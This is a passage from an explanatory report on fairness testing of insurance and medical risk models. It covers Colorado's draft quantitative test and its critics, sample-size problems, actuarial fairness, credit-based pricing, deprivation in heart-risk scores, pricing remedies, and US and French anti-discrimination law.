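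### Matching the criteria to regulators' wording

Regulators in Colorado and New York have proposed tests without naming the criteria behind them. Huang and Hooker interpret Colorado's comparison of approvals and premiums as a test of demographic parity if the insurer makes no adjustments, and of conditional demographic parity if it adjusts for risk factors. They interpret Colorado's later step, which compares a variable's weight with and without race, as a test for proxy discrimination. They also see a test for proxy discrimination in New York's January 2024 proposal, in which the state told insurers to find the variables that "cause differences in outcomes".

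New York also listed several measures of a gap, but did not settle whether an insurer should calculate them before or after adjusting for risk. The choice of measure affects how serious a gap looks. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants. The *adverse impact ratio*, the Black approval rate divided by the white one, is 0.89, which is above the warning threshold of 0.80 used in employment law. But the odds of refusal are 1 to 4 for Black applicants and 1 to 9 for white applicants, so they are 2.25 times as high for Black applicants.

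### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance released its draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, on 27 September 2023 and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft applies to life insurers that use external consumer data to decide whom to insure and at what price. Credit scores, home ownership, court records and any risk score built from them count as external data, while income or assets that applicants declare on the application form count as traditional factors.

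The procedure runs as follows.

1. The insurer estimates the race of everyone who has applied since it began using external data. It must use BIFSG, the method based on names and addresses, and four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
2. It models approvals with logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and compares each group with white applicants. It may adjust for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays out), age, gender and tobacco use.
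3. Testing of approvals stops if the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large at least 5% of the time. It also stops if the difference is under 5 percentage points.
4. The insurer models the premium per $1,000 of face amount in the same way, with linear regression and the same optional adjustments. Testing stops if the difference is not significant or is under 5%.
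5. If either difference reaches its threshold, the insurer fits two further models of the decision, using every traditional and external factor. One includes estimated race and the other does not. If the weight of any external variable differs between them, the draft treats that variable, and the model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.
6. The insurer reports the results to the Division every year.

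The first reports were due in April 2024, but the Division had not adopted the test as of June 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that life, car and health insurers do not have to describe such testing in their annual reports until the Division adopts the test.

The worked example shows a flaw in the fifth step of the procedure. Suppose that the 2,000 customers hold identical life policies, that group A is white and that the insurer knows everyone's race. Group B's average premium is $130 higher, which is 10.6% of the overall average of $1,230, so the insurer must look for the variable responsible. But under the draft, the insurer makes the comparison using its own prices rather than claims. Adding race therefore leaves the weight of low credit at $325, and credit passes the test despite its $125 proxy effect.

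The wording of the premium threshold, a rate at least 5% above the average for all policies, is also unclear. It could mean comparing group B's average premium with the overall average. At discrimination-free prices, group B pays $1,270, which is 3.3% above the average, so the prices would pass. Huang and Hooker instead divide the gap between the groups by the overall average. That gap is $80, or 6.5%, so the same prices fail.

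Errors in estimated race could change the result again. If the labels were wrong for one person in five, regardless of credit, the $80 gap would be measured as $48, or 3.9%, and testing would stop on either reading. Milliman's *Protecting consumers* (2024) notes that the draft does not specify whether insurers should use BIFSG's probabilities or each person's most likely race, although the two can give different gaps.

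### Objections and the industry's counter-proposal

The American Academy of Actuaries supported the aim of the draft but objected to the fifth step for nearly the opposite reason. Adding a variable to a regression usually changes the weights of the others, so with real data and a complicated pricing formula, almost every external variable would show some difference. The draft doesn't exempt small differences. A rule like this would have flagged all 34 companies in the Illinois audit, while Huang and Hooker's 10% threshold flagged 16. The Academy offered to help choose a threshold but did not propose one.

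In 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade body, proposed its own draft. The American Academy of Actuaries described the main changes in its comments. Insurers could choose how to infer race, guided by a list of questions and answers from the Division, and would begin with a screening test. Insurers that found a problem would then identify the variables contributing to it and correct the problem. The Academy welcomed the choice of methods because an insurer could use several and report a range of results. It wanted insurers to act only on variables that contributed "materially".

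The method used to infer race can enlarge or shrink the measured gap, so an insurer with more choice of method could pick the one that made its own gap look smallest. Huang and Hooker's rule that auditors fix every choice before they see the data would prevent this, whichever draft the Division adopted.

Participants in a September 2024 meeting on the ACLI draft also argued that premiums are a poor outcome to test, since much of a life insurance premium depends on things outside the model. The American Academy of Actuaries agreed. This is a fair point about a test meant to isolate the effect of external data. But premiums are what customers pay, and a regulator that stopped testing them would need to test something else, such as the risk class the model assigns to each applicant.

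Consumer groups asked for a stricter standard before the Division drafted its test. In the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Consumer Letter in Support for SB21 169* (2021), they wrote that the bill behind the test would have insurers "prove there is no discriminatory impact". The Division's draft is weaker because it allows a gap that is under 5%, or one that is not statistically significant because there are too few data. It also covers only race and ethnicity, although the law protects other traits, including sex and disability. Equivalence testing comes closer to what the groups wanted, because the insurer must show that any gap is small.

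### How accepted risk factors decide the result

Colorado's draft does not include medical history among the adjustments it allows, and the Academy questioned the omission. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for life insurance, and 100 of the white applicants and 200 of the Black applicants have a serious illness. The insurer refuses 60% of people with a serious illness and 4% of everyone else, whatever their race. It therefore refuses 96 white applicants and 152 Black applicants, a gap of 5.6 percentage points, which is over the threshold. Adjusting for illness removes the gap.

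The draft would require this insurer to search its external variables for the cause of a gap that came from medical records. The Academy is right that this would be misleading. But the extra illness among Black applicants may come from years of worse care, and adjusting for medical history would hide it.

The adjustments that the draft does allow can also hide a gap. Small life policies tend to cost more per $1,000 of coverage than large ones. If agents steered Black customers towards small policies, those customers would pay higher rates, and adjusting for policy type and face amount would make the difference disappear. The Academy instead objects that the policy type category is too broad, because it would group fully underwritten whole life insurance with simple policies meant to pay for a funeral, even though their buyers have different death rates.

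An auditor can calculate the gap with no adjustment, then adjust for age, sex and tobacco use, and then for medical history. A gap that appears only before the medical adjustment points to illness or the care that contributed to it. A gap that remains after every adjustment points to the external data or to something the auditor has not measured. The auditor should not adjust for credit and housing records when those are the records being tested, because doing so would guarantee a better result.

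### How small samples hide gaps

Suppose a small insurer approves 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 24 of 30 Black applicants. The approval rates are 90% and 80%, a 10-point gap that is twice Colorado's threshold. But three more approvals would close the gap, and its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces) is 7.4 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap this large about 17% of the time even if the insurer treated both groups alike, so under the draft, testing stops.

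Under equivalence testing, the verdict on the same data is instead "insufficient information", because the margin of error runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, partly within 5 points and partly outside. The insurer has to collect more data. With 300 Black applicants and the same approval rates, the margin would run from about 6 to 14 points, and the insurer would fail.

Huang and Hooker give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For an 80% chance of showing that a gap exceeds the tolerance, it is:

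people needed = people in a pilot study × (2.49 × standard error in the pilot ÷ distance between the true gap and the tolerance)²

With the small insurer's data as the pilot and a true gap of 10 points, the required sample is 1,030 × (2.49 × 7.4 ÷ 5)², or about 14,000 applicants, about 400 of them Black. Fair insurers need large samples too. Even if the observed approval rate were exactly 90% in both groups, the insurer would need about 110 Black applicants to bring the margin of error within 5 points.

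In very large samples, by contrast, almost any difference is statistically significant. Huang and Hooker criticise Colorado's draft on this ground, but its thresholds of 5 percentage points and 5% already excuse trivial gaps. Small samples are a more serious problem for the draft. The Academy doubts that life insurers receive enough applications from Colorado for reliable results, particularly when they test each product separately.

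The draft partly allows for this by adding each year's applications to those of earlier years. This enlarges the sample but mixes in decisions from models the insurer has since replaced, so years of older approvals could hide a new model's gap. Insurers that use the same vendor's score could instead pool their applicants, which would test the score on far more people, though not each company's rules for using it.

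## Deciding whether to keep, correct or drop a record

An insurer whose model passes every step of Colorado's draft may still charge people more because of debts or addresses that are no fault of theirs, so it has to decide whether to use those records at all. The usual defence of using them is that people with a certain record cost more on average and everyone should pay their own expected cost, so the insurer may charge people with that record more.

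The middle premise is the principle of *actuarial fairness*. *Better Together?* (2021), a paper on fairness in insurance pools, credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with defining a price as fair when each member of the pool pays their expected costs.

### What counts as a person's expected cost

Ann and Beth, the two healthy women with very different records, show the difficulty with this principle. Each belongs to a group of 1,000 people with similar records. Across both groups, 250 people are chronically ill and 200 will go into hospital next year. Suppose a hospital stay costs $20,000 and the insurer sets each premium at the average cost of everyone who looks the same in its files.

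| What the insurer knows | Premiums | Ann pays | Beth pays | Share of the variation in costs that customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 for everyone | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0% |
| Money and housing records | $1,400 or $2,600 | $1,400 | $2,600 | 1% |
| Who is chronically ill | $1,000 or $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 19% |
| Who will go into hospital | $0 or $20,000 | $0 or $20,000 | $0 or $20,000 | 100% |

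Every row satisfies actuarial fairness, given what the insurer knows. Beth's "own" expected cost is therefore $2,000, $2,600 or $1,000, depending on the insurer's files. The last column uses a formula that Barry and Charpentier give for dividing the variation in costs:

variation in costs = variation between classes, which customers bear + variation within classes, which the insurer bears

More accurate risk classes move cost from the insurer to its customers. In the bottom row, prediction is perfect, so people who will need hospital care pay the whole bill in advance and are no longer insured. The principle gives an insurer no reason to stop before that point, so any reason must come from elsewhere, such as the purpose of pooling risk.

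Barry and Charpentier point out that nobody knows the variable that would fully describe a person's risk. An insurer can observe whether Beth went into hospital, but not whether her chance was 5% or 13%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that actuarial fairness is a theoretical idea that cannot, in practice, show whether a personalised risk model is fair.

The same work describes three kinds of solidarity in insurance. In *chance solidarity*, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. In *risk solidarity*, low-risk people subsidise high-risk people, and in *income solidarity*, the subsidy goes to people with little money. Private insurance usually provides only chance solidarity. Charging Ann and Beth different premiums fails to provide even that, because they have similar risks.

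### Responsibility for the record

*Better Together?* notes that actuarial fairness would charge high-risk people more even if they had done nothing to raise their risk. Yet defenders of actuarial fairness sometimes argue that people should not have to bear costs that arise from the actions of others, which makes responsibility relevant. Of the four people with the same unpaid card balance, this argument might justify charging the heavy smoker more, but it does little to justify charging more to the cashier who lost her job, the roofer who had a stroke or the care worker whom banks turned away.

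Philosophers distinguish *option luck*, which follows from choices, from *brute luck*, which people cannot control. Barry and Charpentier find a similar idea in the 2011 European ruling against pricing insurance by sex, in which the judge reasoned that people have no influence over their sex. Money and housing records usually reflect both kinds of luck. A tenant chooses to move, but perhaps only because the rent has doubled. Some people who chose a home on a flood plain could not afford to live anywhere else.

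New evidence about causes can also change the moral judgement. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, charging smokers more would have meant charging them for their genes. Insurers did not use smoking in their mortality tables until the 1980s.

### How American policymakers judged credit scores

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat examined how people argue about these questions in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from American debates about credit scores in car insurance. Insurers started from a strong position, because state laws treat a price as fair if it matches expected losses. By the late 1990s most regulators also accepted that the scores predicted claims.

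Regulators and legislators nevertheless asked why the scores worked. Insurers replied that nobody could prove the cause behind any rating factor, but they also offered the explanation that people who are careful with bills are careful with cars. Jay Bradford, the Arkansas insurance commissioner, pointed to low income instead, since poorer drivers claim for small repairs that richer drivers pay for themselves.

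Both explanations fit the same statistics. Policymakers were generally willing to let insurers charge more for carelessness, but many objected to charging more for low pay. They also asked how people got low scores. David Woodward, a Michigan state representative, described grandparents who had little credit history because they had paid cash for everything. Many policymakers thought avoiding debt deserved praise.

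Their main response was to make exceptions. Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law that lists "extraordinary life circumstances", including serious illness, divorce, a death in the close family, three months or more of involuntary unemployment, and military service overseas. These exceptions help the cashier and the roofer only if they know the exceptions exist and prove that they qualify. They don't help the care worker, because unequal lending is not on the list.

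Outright bans were rare. Kiviat counts only two that passed after extended legislative debate, in Massachusetts for car insurance and in Maryland for home insurance. When polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban in 2006, the industry spent $5 million campaigning against it, arguing that people with good credit would have to subsidise people with bad credit. Policymakers readily agreed that insurers should not raise premiums because of bad luck, but hardly anyone objected to lowering them because of good luck. Since the surcharges pay for the discounts, objecting only to the surcharges leaves most of the system in place.

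Kiviat's evidence comes from public hearings, so it shows which arguments people were prepared to make in public and not necessarily what motivated them.

### The insurer's reply about subsidies and selection

Insurers reply that if they ignore a known risk, someone else has to pay for it. They are right, and a single premium of $2,000 would cost people with records like Ann's an extra $600.

An insurer that drops a predictive record on its own may also lose customers and money. Suppose a rival uses the records and offers Ann's group cover for $1,500. If the whole group leaves, the first insurer keeps 1,000 people who each cost $2,600 and pay $2,000, so it loses $600,000 a year. This is a form of *adverse selection*, in which low-risk people leave a pool that charges everyone the same.

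The argument is much weaker against a rule that binds every insurer, because no rival can then use the record to attract Ann's group. Private companies still sell car insurance in Massachusetts, where they may not use credit scores. This example is only a limited guide to life insurance, because the state requires drivers to have car insurance and nobody has to buy life insurance.

Customers may also know things about their health that the insurer does not. Someone who suspects a serious illness has a reason to buy more cover, whatever the insurer's rivals do. That is a reason to ask about health, but using a housing record can make the problem worse. Healthy people in Beth's group have an expected cost of $1,000 and face a premium of $2,600. If half of the 800 healthy people drop their cover, the average cost of the remaining 600 people in the group rises to about $3,670. Healthy people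 leaving in this way would fit RGA's finding that people with the worst credit scores were much more likely to drop their life policies early, although lack of money would also explain it.

### Heart-risk scores that include deprivation

Doctors, by contrast, use records of poverty to help decide whether to offer treatment, such as statins, which lower cholesterol. They estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years, and several of the calculators they use deliberately include a measure of neighbourhood deprivation.

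In *Socioeconomic Deprivation* (2022), Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues tested what happens when a risk score leaves out deprivation. They followed 15,506 people in Scotland who had no heart disease at the start, and compared three scores. The Scottish score, ASSIGN, includes deprivation, but the European SCORE2 and the American Pooled Cohort Equations do not. Before comparing the scores, they adjusted each one to the overall level of risk in their sample. The table gives the predicted risk, followed by the share of people who had an event within ten years.

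| Score | Includes deprivation | Most deprived fifth of areas | Least deprived fifth of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE2 | No | 4.63% predicted, 6.43% observed | 4.72% predicted, 3.97% observed |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | No | 4.66% predicted, 6.69% observed | 4.85% predicted, 4.22% observed |
| ASSIGN | Yes | 8.39% predicted, 9.13% observed | 6.45% predicted, 6.21% observed |

Each score counts slightly different events, so only the gaps between prediction and outcome can be compared across rows. SCORE2 missed 28% of the risk in the most deprived areas. ASSIGN missed 8%, a shortfall small enough to be chance. The two scores without deprivation included smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, so deprivation indicated risk beyond what those factors captured. Leaving deprivation out would deny some poor patients treatment that richer patients with a lower real risk would receive.

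QRISK3, the current version of a British calculator that has included area deprivation since 2007, gives it considerable weight. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* used records from 7.9 million patients in England. For women, each five-point rise on the Townsend score, a measure of deprivation, went with a 47% higher rate of heart disease and stroke after adjustment for the other risk factors. That is more than the increase for rheumatoid arthritis (24%) and less than for treated high blood pressure (71%). Suppose a woman has a ten-year risk of 8%. An otherwise identical woman whose neighbourhood scores five points higher would have a risk of about 11.5%:

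1 − (1 − 0.08)^1.47 = 0.115

The study classed a risk of 10% or more as high, in line with British guidelines, so only the second woman would be in the high-risk group.

### PREVENT and the objections to area deprivation

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, leave out race, which the Pooled Cohort Equations had used, and offer a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code as an optional input. The index has a small effect. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated the risk of a 50-year-old with otherwise average values. Moving from the least to the most deprived tenth of ZIP codes raised ten-year risk from 1.6% to 2.0% for a woman and from 2.5% to 3.3% for a man. Both remain far below 7.5%, the level at which American guidelines recommend considering drugs for high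 blood pressure. By comparison, raising the woman's systolic blood pressure from 90 to 200 increased her risk from 1.4% to 8.2%.

Neighbourhood is also a poor guide to a person's own circumstances. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health* (Xia, An and colleagues, 2024) compared the circumstances of 26,316 American adults with those of their census tracts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two scored 0.18 for education, 0.21 for income and 0.01 for unemployment. Adding the area measures to the Pooled Cohort Equations did not improve their ranking of people by risk, though it slightly improved calibration. Adding the person's own circumstances as well slightly improved the ranking among Black participants.

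Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, support including deprivation but raise two more problems. A deprivation index combines income, crime, schooling and other factors, and nobody has established which of them matter most for heart disease. Neighbourhoods also become richer or poorer, so the score needs regular updating. According to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, PREVENT is also limited because about 80% of the participants whose data were used to develop the equations were white, and the version with deprivation relied on a subset of these participants.

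The deprivation index does not fully replace race either. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied PREVENT and the older equations to patients of a Nashville medical centre, using the index for nearly all of them. Among 36,430 patients not taking statins, PREVENT cut the number eligible by 78% overall and by 81% among Black patients. Part of this fall was a correction, because the older equations overestimated risk. But with a threshold of 3% instead of 7.5%, 33% more white patients and 5% fewer Black patients were eligible than under the older equations. The index narrowed the gap between Black and other patients at least partly by lowering the other patients' scores.

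The main reason to include deprivation is therefore to estimate poor patients' risk accurately, not to rank patients better. The case for including it is strong for the British scores. For PREVENT, the index is probably worth using but will change few decisions.

### Why the same record can help in a clinic and harm in a price

Suppose an insurer covered people against the heart events SCORE2 predicts and set premiums in proportion to predicted risk. Correcting the score for deprivation would raise premiums by 39% in the most deprived areas and lower them by 16% in the least deprived. If a clinic made the same correction, more poor patients would get treatment.

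*Predictably unequal*, a paper on fairness in medical prediction, explains this by whether the people involved have competing interests. A lender and a borrower do, and the paper calls predictions in such cases "polar" because one end of the scale is bad for the person. A doctor and a patient usually both want the patient to get the right treatment, so an accurate prediction helps both. Loi and Christen (2021) likewise argue that inaccurate predictions have different consequences in private insurance and in medical diagnosis.

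The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the score is used for treatment or insurance. A healthy woman in a poor neighbourhood whose heart score is too high may be offered a statin. She can discuss it, have a blood test or decline. The mistake could still harm her, because statins can cause muscle problems and diabetes. But if the mistake makes her insurance premium too high, she can only pay it or go without cover, and she may never learn which record raised it.

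Interests can still conflict in a medical setting. If a hospital has 50 places on a home-visit scheme, raising one patient's score moves another down the queue. A health plan could also use a score meant for nursing to avoid recruiting expensive members. The important questions are what decision follows from the score and who loses if the score is wrong.

### What the remedies cost

The insurer with 2,000 customers in groups A and B has records of low credit that partly reveal group membership. It can keep the record, drop it, average out the group effect with a discrimination-free price, or constrain the formula to meet a fairness condition. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a customer's price and their expected cost.

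| Choice | Good credit | Low credit | Price gap between groups | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the record | $1,100 | $1,425 | $130 | $137 |
| Average out the group effect | $1,150 | $1,350 | $80 | $150 |
| Drop the record | $1,230 | $1,230 | $0 | $210 |
| Constrain the formula so that each group's price matches its cost | $850 | $1,800 | $380 | $335 |

*Dropping the record* costs 1,200 customers with good credit $130 each and saves 800 customers with low credit $195 each. Both totals are $156,000. The insurer loses the same amount each year if every customer with good credit leaves for a rival that still uses credit.

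*Averaging out the group effect* loses much less accuracy, but everyone with low credit still pays $200 more, whatever caused their debts. Stronger adjustments can overshoot. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared fairness methods with a standard pricing model and found that several redistributed so much that they reversed the original difference in risk. An insurer or regulator could choose a point on a continuum from individual risk pricing to full solidarity, as *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) proposes.

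*Replacing the record with a direct health measure* works well when the record is only an indirect sign of an illness that a test can find. In Ann and Beth's case, it removes the $1,600 overcharge on every healthy person in Beth's group and predicts better. But the tests cost money and take time, and people have to share more private information. The higher charge also moves from people who look poor to people who are ill, who would pay $9,000. Charging ill people more may be acceptable for a large life insurance policy, but it defeats much of the purpose of health insurance.

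*Changing the target* suits programmes that offer help. The drawback, as Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment showed, is that the people chosen account for less of the spending. A life insurer has less to gain from this, because death is already the event it pays for.

*Constraining the formula* has its clearest use in risk-adjusted payments to health plans, where a formula that predicts too little for some group gives plans a reason to avoid its members. In the example, a formula based on credit alone pays $1,295 on average for members of group B, who cost $1,420. An ordinary formula minimises only the prediction error. A constrained one adds a penalty:

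minimise: sum of (cost − payment)² + λ × (average underpayment for group B)²

λ sets how much weight the shortfall gets. When λ is zero, the formula is the ordinary one, and as λ grows, the underpayment shrinks towards zero. If the total paid is held constant, the payments approach those in the bottom row of the table, where each group's payments match its costs.

The result in this example is poor because credit is the only record the formula can use. The plan now receives $1,800 for a member of group A with low credit who costs $1,200, and $850 for a member of group B with good credit who costs $1,300. It would want to recruit the first and avoid the second. Real payment formulas have many diagnoses to adjust and can meet a constraint with a much smaller loss of accuracy. In 2020 Anna Zink and Sherri Rose tested constrained formulas on American insurance claims. They reported that fairness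 for underpaid groups improved by up to 98%, while overall fit fell by about 4%.

The condition has to suit the use. Matching each group's payments to its costs protects group B when a government pays the plan, but the same condition would make group B pay $380 more than group A if it were applied to premiums.

*Restricting the score's use by contract* does not reduce accuracy, because the model stays the same. LexisNexis does this with its health data. But the people being scored are not parties to the contract and cannot see whether the buyer follows it. A useful contract would name the permitted decisions, keep the scores away from pricing staff, and let an outsider inspect the pricing formula to check that the buyer complies.

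### Length of residence in two uses

A builder who has to decide about one record can work through five steps.

1. Name the decision the score will affect, and who loses if the score is too high or too low.
2. Measure what the record adds for people who are alike in everything the company already knows.
3. Find the most likely reason it predicts, and check whether a direct question or test would do better.
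4. Test whether it stands in for a protected trait, and compare the relevant errors across groups.
5. Choose the least costly remedy that fixes the fault, then repeat the tests on the corrected model.

Suppose a health plan wants to use frequent moves to choose which new members a nurse should call. The main danger is that a score that is too low may leave a sick person without help. Records of moves may add information because new members have no claims, and people without stable housing put off medicines and care. The plan should test whether frequent moves predict illness among members of the same age who all rent or all own, using hospital admissions or blood tests as the outcome instead of cost. It should also check how many sick people the score misses in each racial group.

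If frequent moves still predict illness, the plan should keep the record and can call members sooner if they have moved several times recently. A long stay at one address should not move anyone down the list, because a sick widow may have lived in the same house for thirty years. During the call, the nurse can ask whether the member has somewhere secure to live. The plan can then use the answer instead of the address history, because it is better information. The main drawback is that the plan has to make some extra calls.

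Suppose a life insurer wants to charge applicants more if they have moved often. A score that is too high makes a healthy person pay more for years. The insurer already has the applicant's age, smoking status and medical history, and often a blood test. The large studies of credit and prescription scores do not measure how much length of residence would add to this information, so the insurer would have to show on its own data that it improves predictions.

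The reason a record is predictive is also doubtful. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked 1,095 American adults about data that companies described as predictive. Of these, 36% thought it fair for lenders to use the number of addresses a person had in the past five years, and 37% thought it unfair. Objectors often pointed out that a move may follow an eviction or a military transfer, and an address file rarely shows which.

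The insurer should drop the record of address changes and rely on the medical questions. People who move often are more likely to be tenants, and tenants are more likely to be Black, so the record could easily stand in for race. A discrimination-free price would remove that effect but would still charge a healthy tenant more for moving because the rent rose. Exceptions for forced moves would require applicants to prove why they left each address. Even a clear gain in predicting deaths would not be enough to justify keeping the record, because the insurer would still need a reason to charge the soldier and the evicted tenant the same higher price.

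## Checking the model against the law

As of December 2026, whether a company may charge people more for moving often depends mainly on what it sells and where. A life insurer that does this probably breaks no law in most American states. A company selling ordinary health insurance to individuals is not allowed to, however well residence records predict illness.

| Decision in the United States | May money and housing records affect it? | Main limit |
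|---|---|---|
| Premium for an individual or small-employer health plan | No | Four permitted rating factors |
| Premium for a large employer's health plan | Yes, for the workforce as a whole | No employee may pay more because of their own health |
| Premium for a short-term health policy | Usually | State law |
| Premium for life insurance | Usually | State bans on unfair discrimination, and credit reporting law |
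| Choice of patients for a nurse to call | Yes | Federal ban on discrimination in health care |

### Health premiums

The Affordable Care Act lets insurers vary premiums for individual and small-employer plans only by age, tobacco use, area of residence and whether the plan covers one person or a family. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and smokers at most one and a half times as much as non-smokers. New York and Vermont also forbid pricing by age. If Ann and Beth are the same age, live in the same area and do not smoke, insurers must charge them the same for the same plan, whatever their credit files contain.

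"Area" here means a rating area, which each state draws, usually from whole counties. An insurer must treat everyone in a rating area alike. It may charge more in one rating area than another, but not because someone lives in a poor census tract, has been evicted or has lived only briefly at their current address.

Some health coverage is not subject to these limits, as the federal Department of Health and Human Services explained in its rules on discrimination in health care (HHS, 2024). Grandfathered plans, which date from before the Act became law in March 2010, are exempt. Some slightly newer plans are exempt in practice because federal officials have declined to enforce the limits against them since 2013. Short-term policies fall outside the federal definition of individual health insurance. The NAIC's survey of insurers left them out, so the evidence on pricing is weakest for the policies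 that the law restricts least.

An insurer may set a large employer's price from the expected cost of the whole workforce. Some employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and buy stop-loss insurance against very large ones. The four-factor rule does not cover stop-loss insurance, which helps explain why Merit Medicine built its risk model for that market.

An insurer could also keep its premiums the same and advertise only to people with low health scores. Federal rules forbid health insurers from marketing their plans in ways that discourage people with significant health needs from joining. They also forbid marketing that discriminates by predicted disability or life expectancy, which are close to what a health score measures.

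### Life insurance and credit reporting law

No federal law lists the factors a life insurer may use. Most states have adopted some version of an NAIC model law, which forbids different rates for people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". Ann and Beth are equally healthy, but the insurer puts them in different classes based on its files. Beth has little protection under the law because regulators usually accept a class if the insurer can show that people in it die at a different rate.

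The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows insurers to use consumer reports in underwriting under certain conditions. An insurer that refuses someone or charges them more because of a report must tell them, name the company that supplied it, and explain that they can get a free copy and dispute errors. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that insurers owe a new customer this notice only if the customer pays more than they would have if the insurer had ignored their credit. An insurer therefore doesn't have to notify a new customer whose middling credit only kept them from getting a discount. The policymakers Kiviat studied similarly objected to surcharges for bad luck but not to discounts for good luck.

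LexisNexis keeps its health score outside this system by forbidding buyers to use it to decide eligibility for insurance. Under the notice attached to the score, buyers also may not use it for any other purpose for which the Act allows a consumer report. Insurance underwriting is one of those purposes, and the Act treats a higher charge in underwriting as an adverse decision. The notice therefore probably rules out using the score to price an individual's policy.

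Whether the score is legally a consumer report depends partly on how the seller expects buyers to use the data, so a notice does not settle the question. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had sold profiles to employers without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act, even though its terms of service told users not to use the profiles that way. A data company that knew a client was using its health score to set premiums could face a similar charge.

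### Whether the law protects poor people

American law mostly does not treat poverty as a protected trait. Neither Colorado's insurance statute nor the federal ban on discrimination in health care lists income. In *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to give poor people the special constitutional protection it gives racial minorities. Congress has protected them in narrower settings, for example by barring lenders from refusing credit because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Some states and cities also stop landlords from turning away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. These laws do not cover a life insurer's use of eviction records.

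If a score raises premiums for poor applicants by the same amount whatever their race, and every racial group is equally poor, an audit for racial discrimination will find none, and the insurer will probably have broken no law. Comparing prices across income bands is therefore good practice, though the law does not require it.

French law gives poor people more protection. Law 2008-496, the main civil law on discrimination, has prohibited discrimination based on place of residence since 2014. Since 2016 it has also prohibited discrimination based on a person's particular vulnerability because of their economic situation, if that vulnerability is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. The law applies to the supply of goods and services, including insurance. But for most grounds, though not origin or supposed race, it allows a difference in treatment that has a legitimate aim and uses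 necessary and appropriate means. Insurers can argue that accurate pricing meets this condition, and French insurers already price car and home cover by location.

France's criminal code lists the same grounds. Refusing to supply a service, or attaching conditions to it, on any of these grounds can bring up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The code lets insurers select by state of health when they cover death, injury or incapacity for work. It has no similar exception for economic vulnerability, and its exception for place of residence applies to suppliers who would be in obvious danger.

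French law applies to insurance, but it is less clear how much it would change a price. Refusing applicants because they live in a poor neighbourhood looks legally risky for the insurer. Charging more for frequent moves is harder to classify, because the number of moves is not a place of residence, and the applicant would have to show that the insurer treated it as a sign of hardship.

### Colorado's statute

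Colorado has gone further than any other state in requiring insurers to test their models for fairness. *Senate Bill 21-169*, signed in July 2021, lists credit scores, home ownership, location, education, occupation and court records as external consumer data. It covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and decisions about which care a plan will pay for. The protected traits are race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.

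The use of external data, or of a model built on it, counts as unfair discrimination if three things are true:

1. The data or model correlates with a protected trait.
2. Using it leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
3. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

The definition does not require intent. Its third condition is hard to apply, for example to the insurer with 2,000 customers. Low credit is more common in group B, and group B pays $130 more on average under the model without group data, so the first two conditions hold. Group B also costs $380 more than group A. If the commissioner compares the groups' prices with their losses, the insurer complies, because the $130 difference in price is smaller than the $380 difference in cost. But the model charges $325 for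 low credit, which adds only $200 to anyone's cost. If the commissioner judges each record separately, the other $125 is unjustified. The legislature did not choose between these readings and left the method to the commissioner.

The law sets some limits on testing. Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race, so Colorado's draft test relies on estimates of race. Life insurers do not have to test medical history, family history or behaviour that bears directly on a person's risk of death, unless a model combines these with external data. The rules must give insurers a reasonable time to fix a model that fails.

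Customers will learn little from the results. The documents the Division of Insurance obtains under the statute are confidential, and a customer who sues an insurer cannot get them from the Division or use them as evidence. The commissioner may publish combined figures.

### Colorado's regulation and the missing test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* turns part of the statute into duties for insurers. The original version applied to life insurers from 14 November 2023, and the amended version added car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. The regulation covers only race, although the statute protects many other traits.

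An insurer that uses external data must make its board of directors, or a board committee, responsible for oversight. It must keep an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models, state the purpose of each, and monitor the models for changes in performance. When external data leads to a decision against a customer, the insurer must give them enough information to do something about it, which would help someone whose file contains another person's debts.

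An insurer that buys a score still has these duties, because it stays responsible for what its vendors supply. A vendor that wants to keep its methods from the insurer may send documents directly to the Division. When external data informs a health plan's decision to refuse or change a request for care, the plan must also ensure that a medical provider is ultimately responsible for that decision. Medical records do not count as external data for health plans.

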